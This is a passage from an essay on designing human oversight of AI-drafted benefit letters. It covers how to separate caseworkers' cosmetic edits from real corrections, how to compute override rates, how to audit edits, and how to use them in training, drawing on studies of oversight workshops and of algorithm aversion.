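These measures all take up people's time or restrict what they can do, and slight control was attractive partly because it was easy. If an office asks for a label, a reason and a first calculation on every letter, its staff may resent the system as much as if they couldn't change anything.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that had graded 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases or looking for the AI's weak spots, and they wanted to contribute something meaningful. The workshops were small and measured people's experience, but didn't test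 which approach caught the most errors. Staff can't review only the interesting cases, because a random audit has to include boring ones too, but the office can limit the boring part to a few dozen letters a month.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the cosmetic control but stop counting its use as evidence about errors. The caseworker can rewrite any greeting without giving a label or a reason, and her version goes out, but the office excludes those edits from its override rate. In the example above, the rate would fall from 52% to 4.8%, the share of letters she marked as corrections, which is much easier for a manager to interpret.

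The two kinds of edit should also be handled differently in training. Before using edits to the wording, the developer replaces the amount in both versions with the same placeholder, so that the model can't learn anything about amounts from a change in tone. Because 18 of the 48 corrections are wrong, an auditor checks them first and passes only the confirmed ones to the people who maintain the calculation or train the model to do it.

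This should not make staff much less willing to accept the system. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, slight control was enough for people to accept a model even though nobody used their changes to improve it, and the caseworker keeps full control over her wording. She might still feel ignored if she learned that the office discards her edits, which is another reason to use them for style. None of those experiments tested this arrangement, so an office should watch whether staff start working around the system after the change.

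The office also loses some information. Even planners' small forecast changes were in the right direction slightly more often than not, so a company that soon learns its actual sales might do better to keep them and give them little weight. A benefits office rarely learns the correct amounts, so the €6 nudges are more likely to mislead it than to help. They are also the hardest edits to classify, because they change the one figure that matters and the caseworker may sincerely think of them as corrections. The office could decide that an amount is never a matter of taste and require an objection for any change to it, though this would take away a little control that the caseworker enjoyed.

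Some real corrections will still end up among the cosmetic edits. A caseworker in a hurry may fix a wrong date while rewriting the paragraph around it and forget to label the correction. The monthly audit should include a few dozen letters with edits marked as preferences or left unmarked. If the auditor keeps finding corrected facts among these edits, the office should move those facts from the free-text box into separate fields and treat every change to them as a possible correction.
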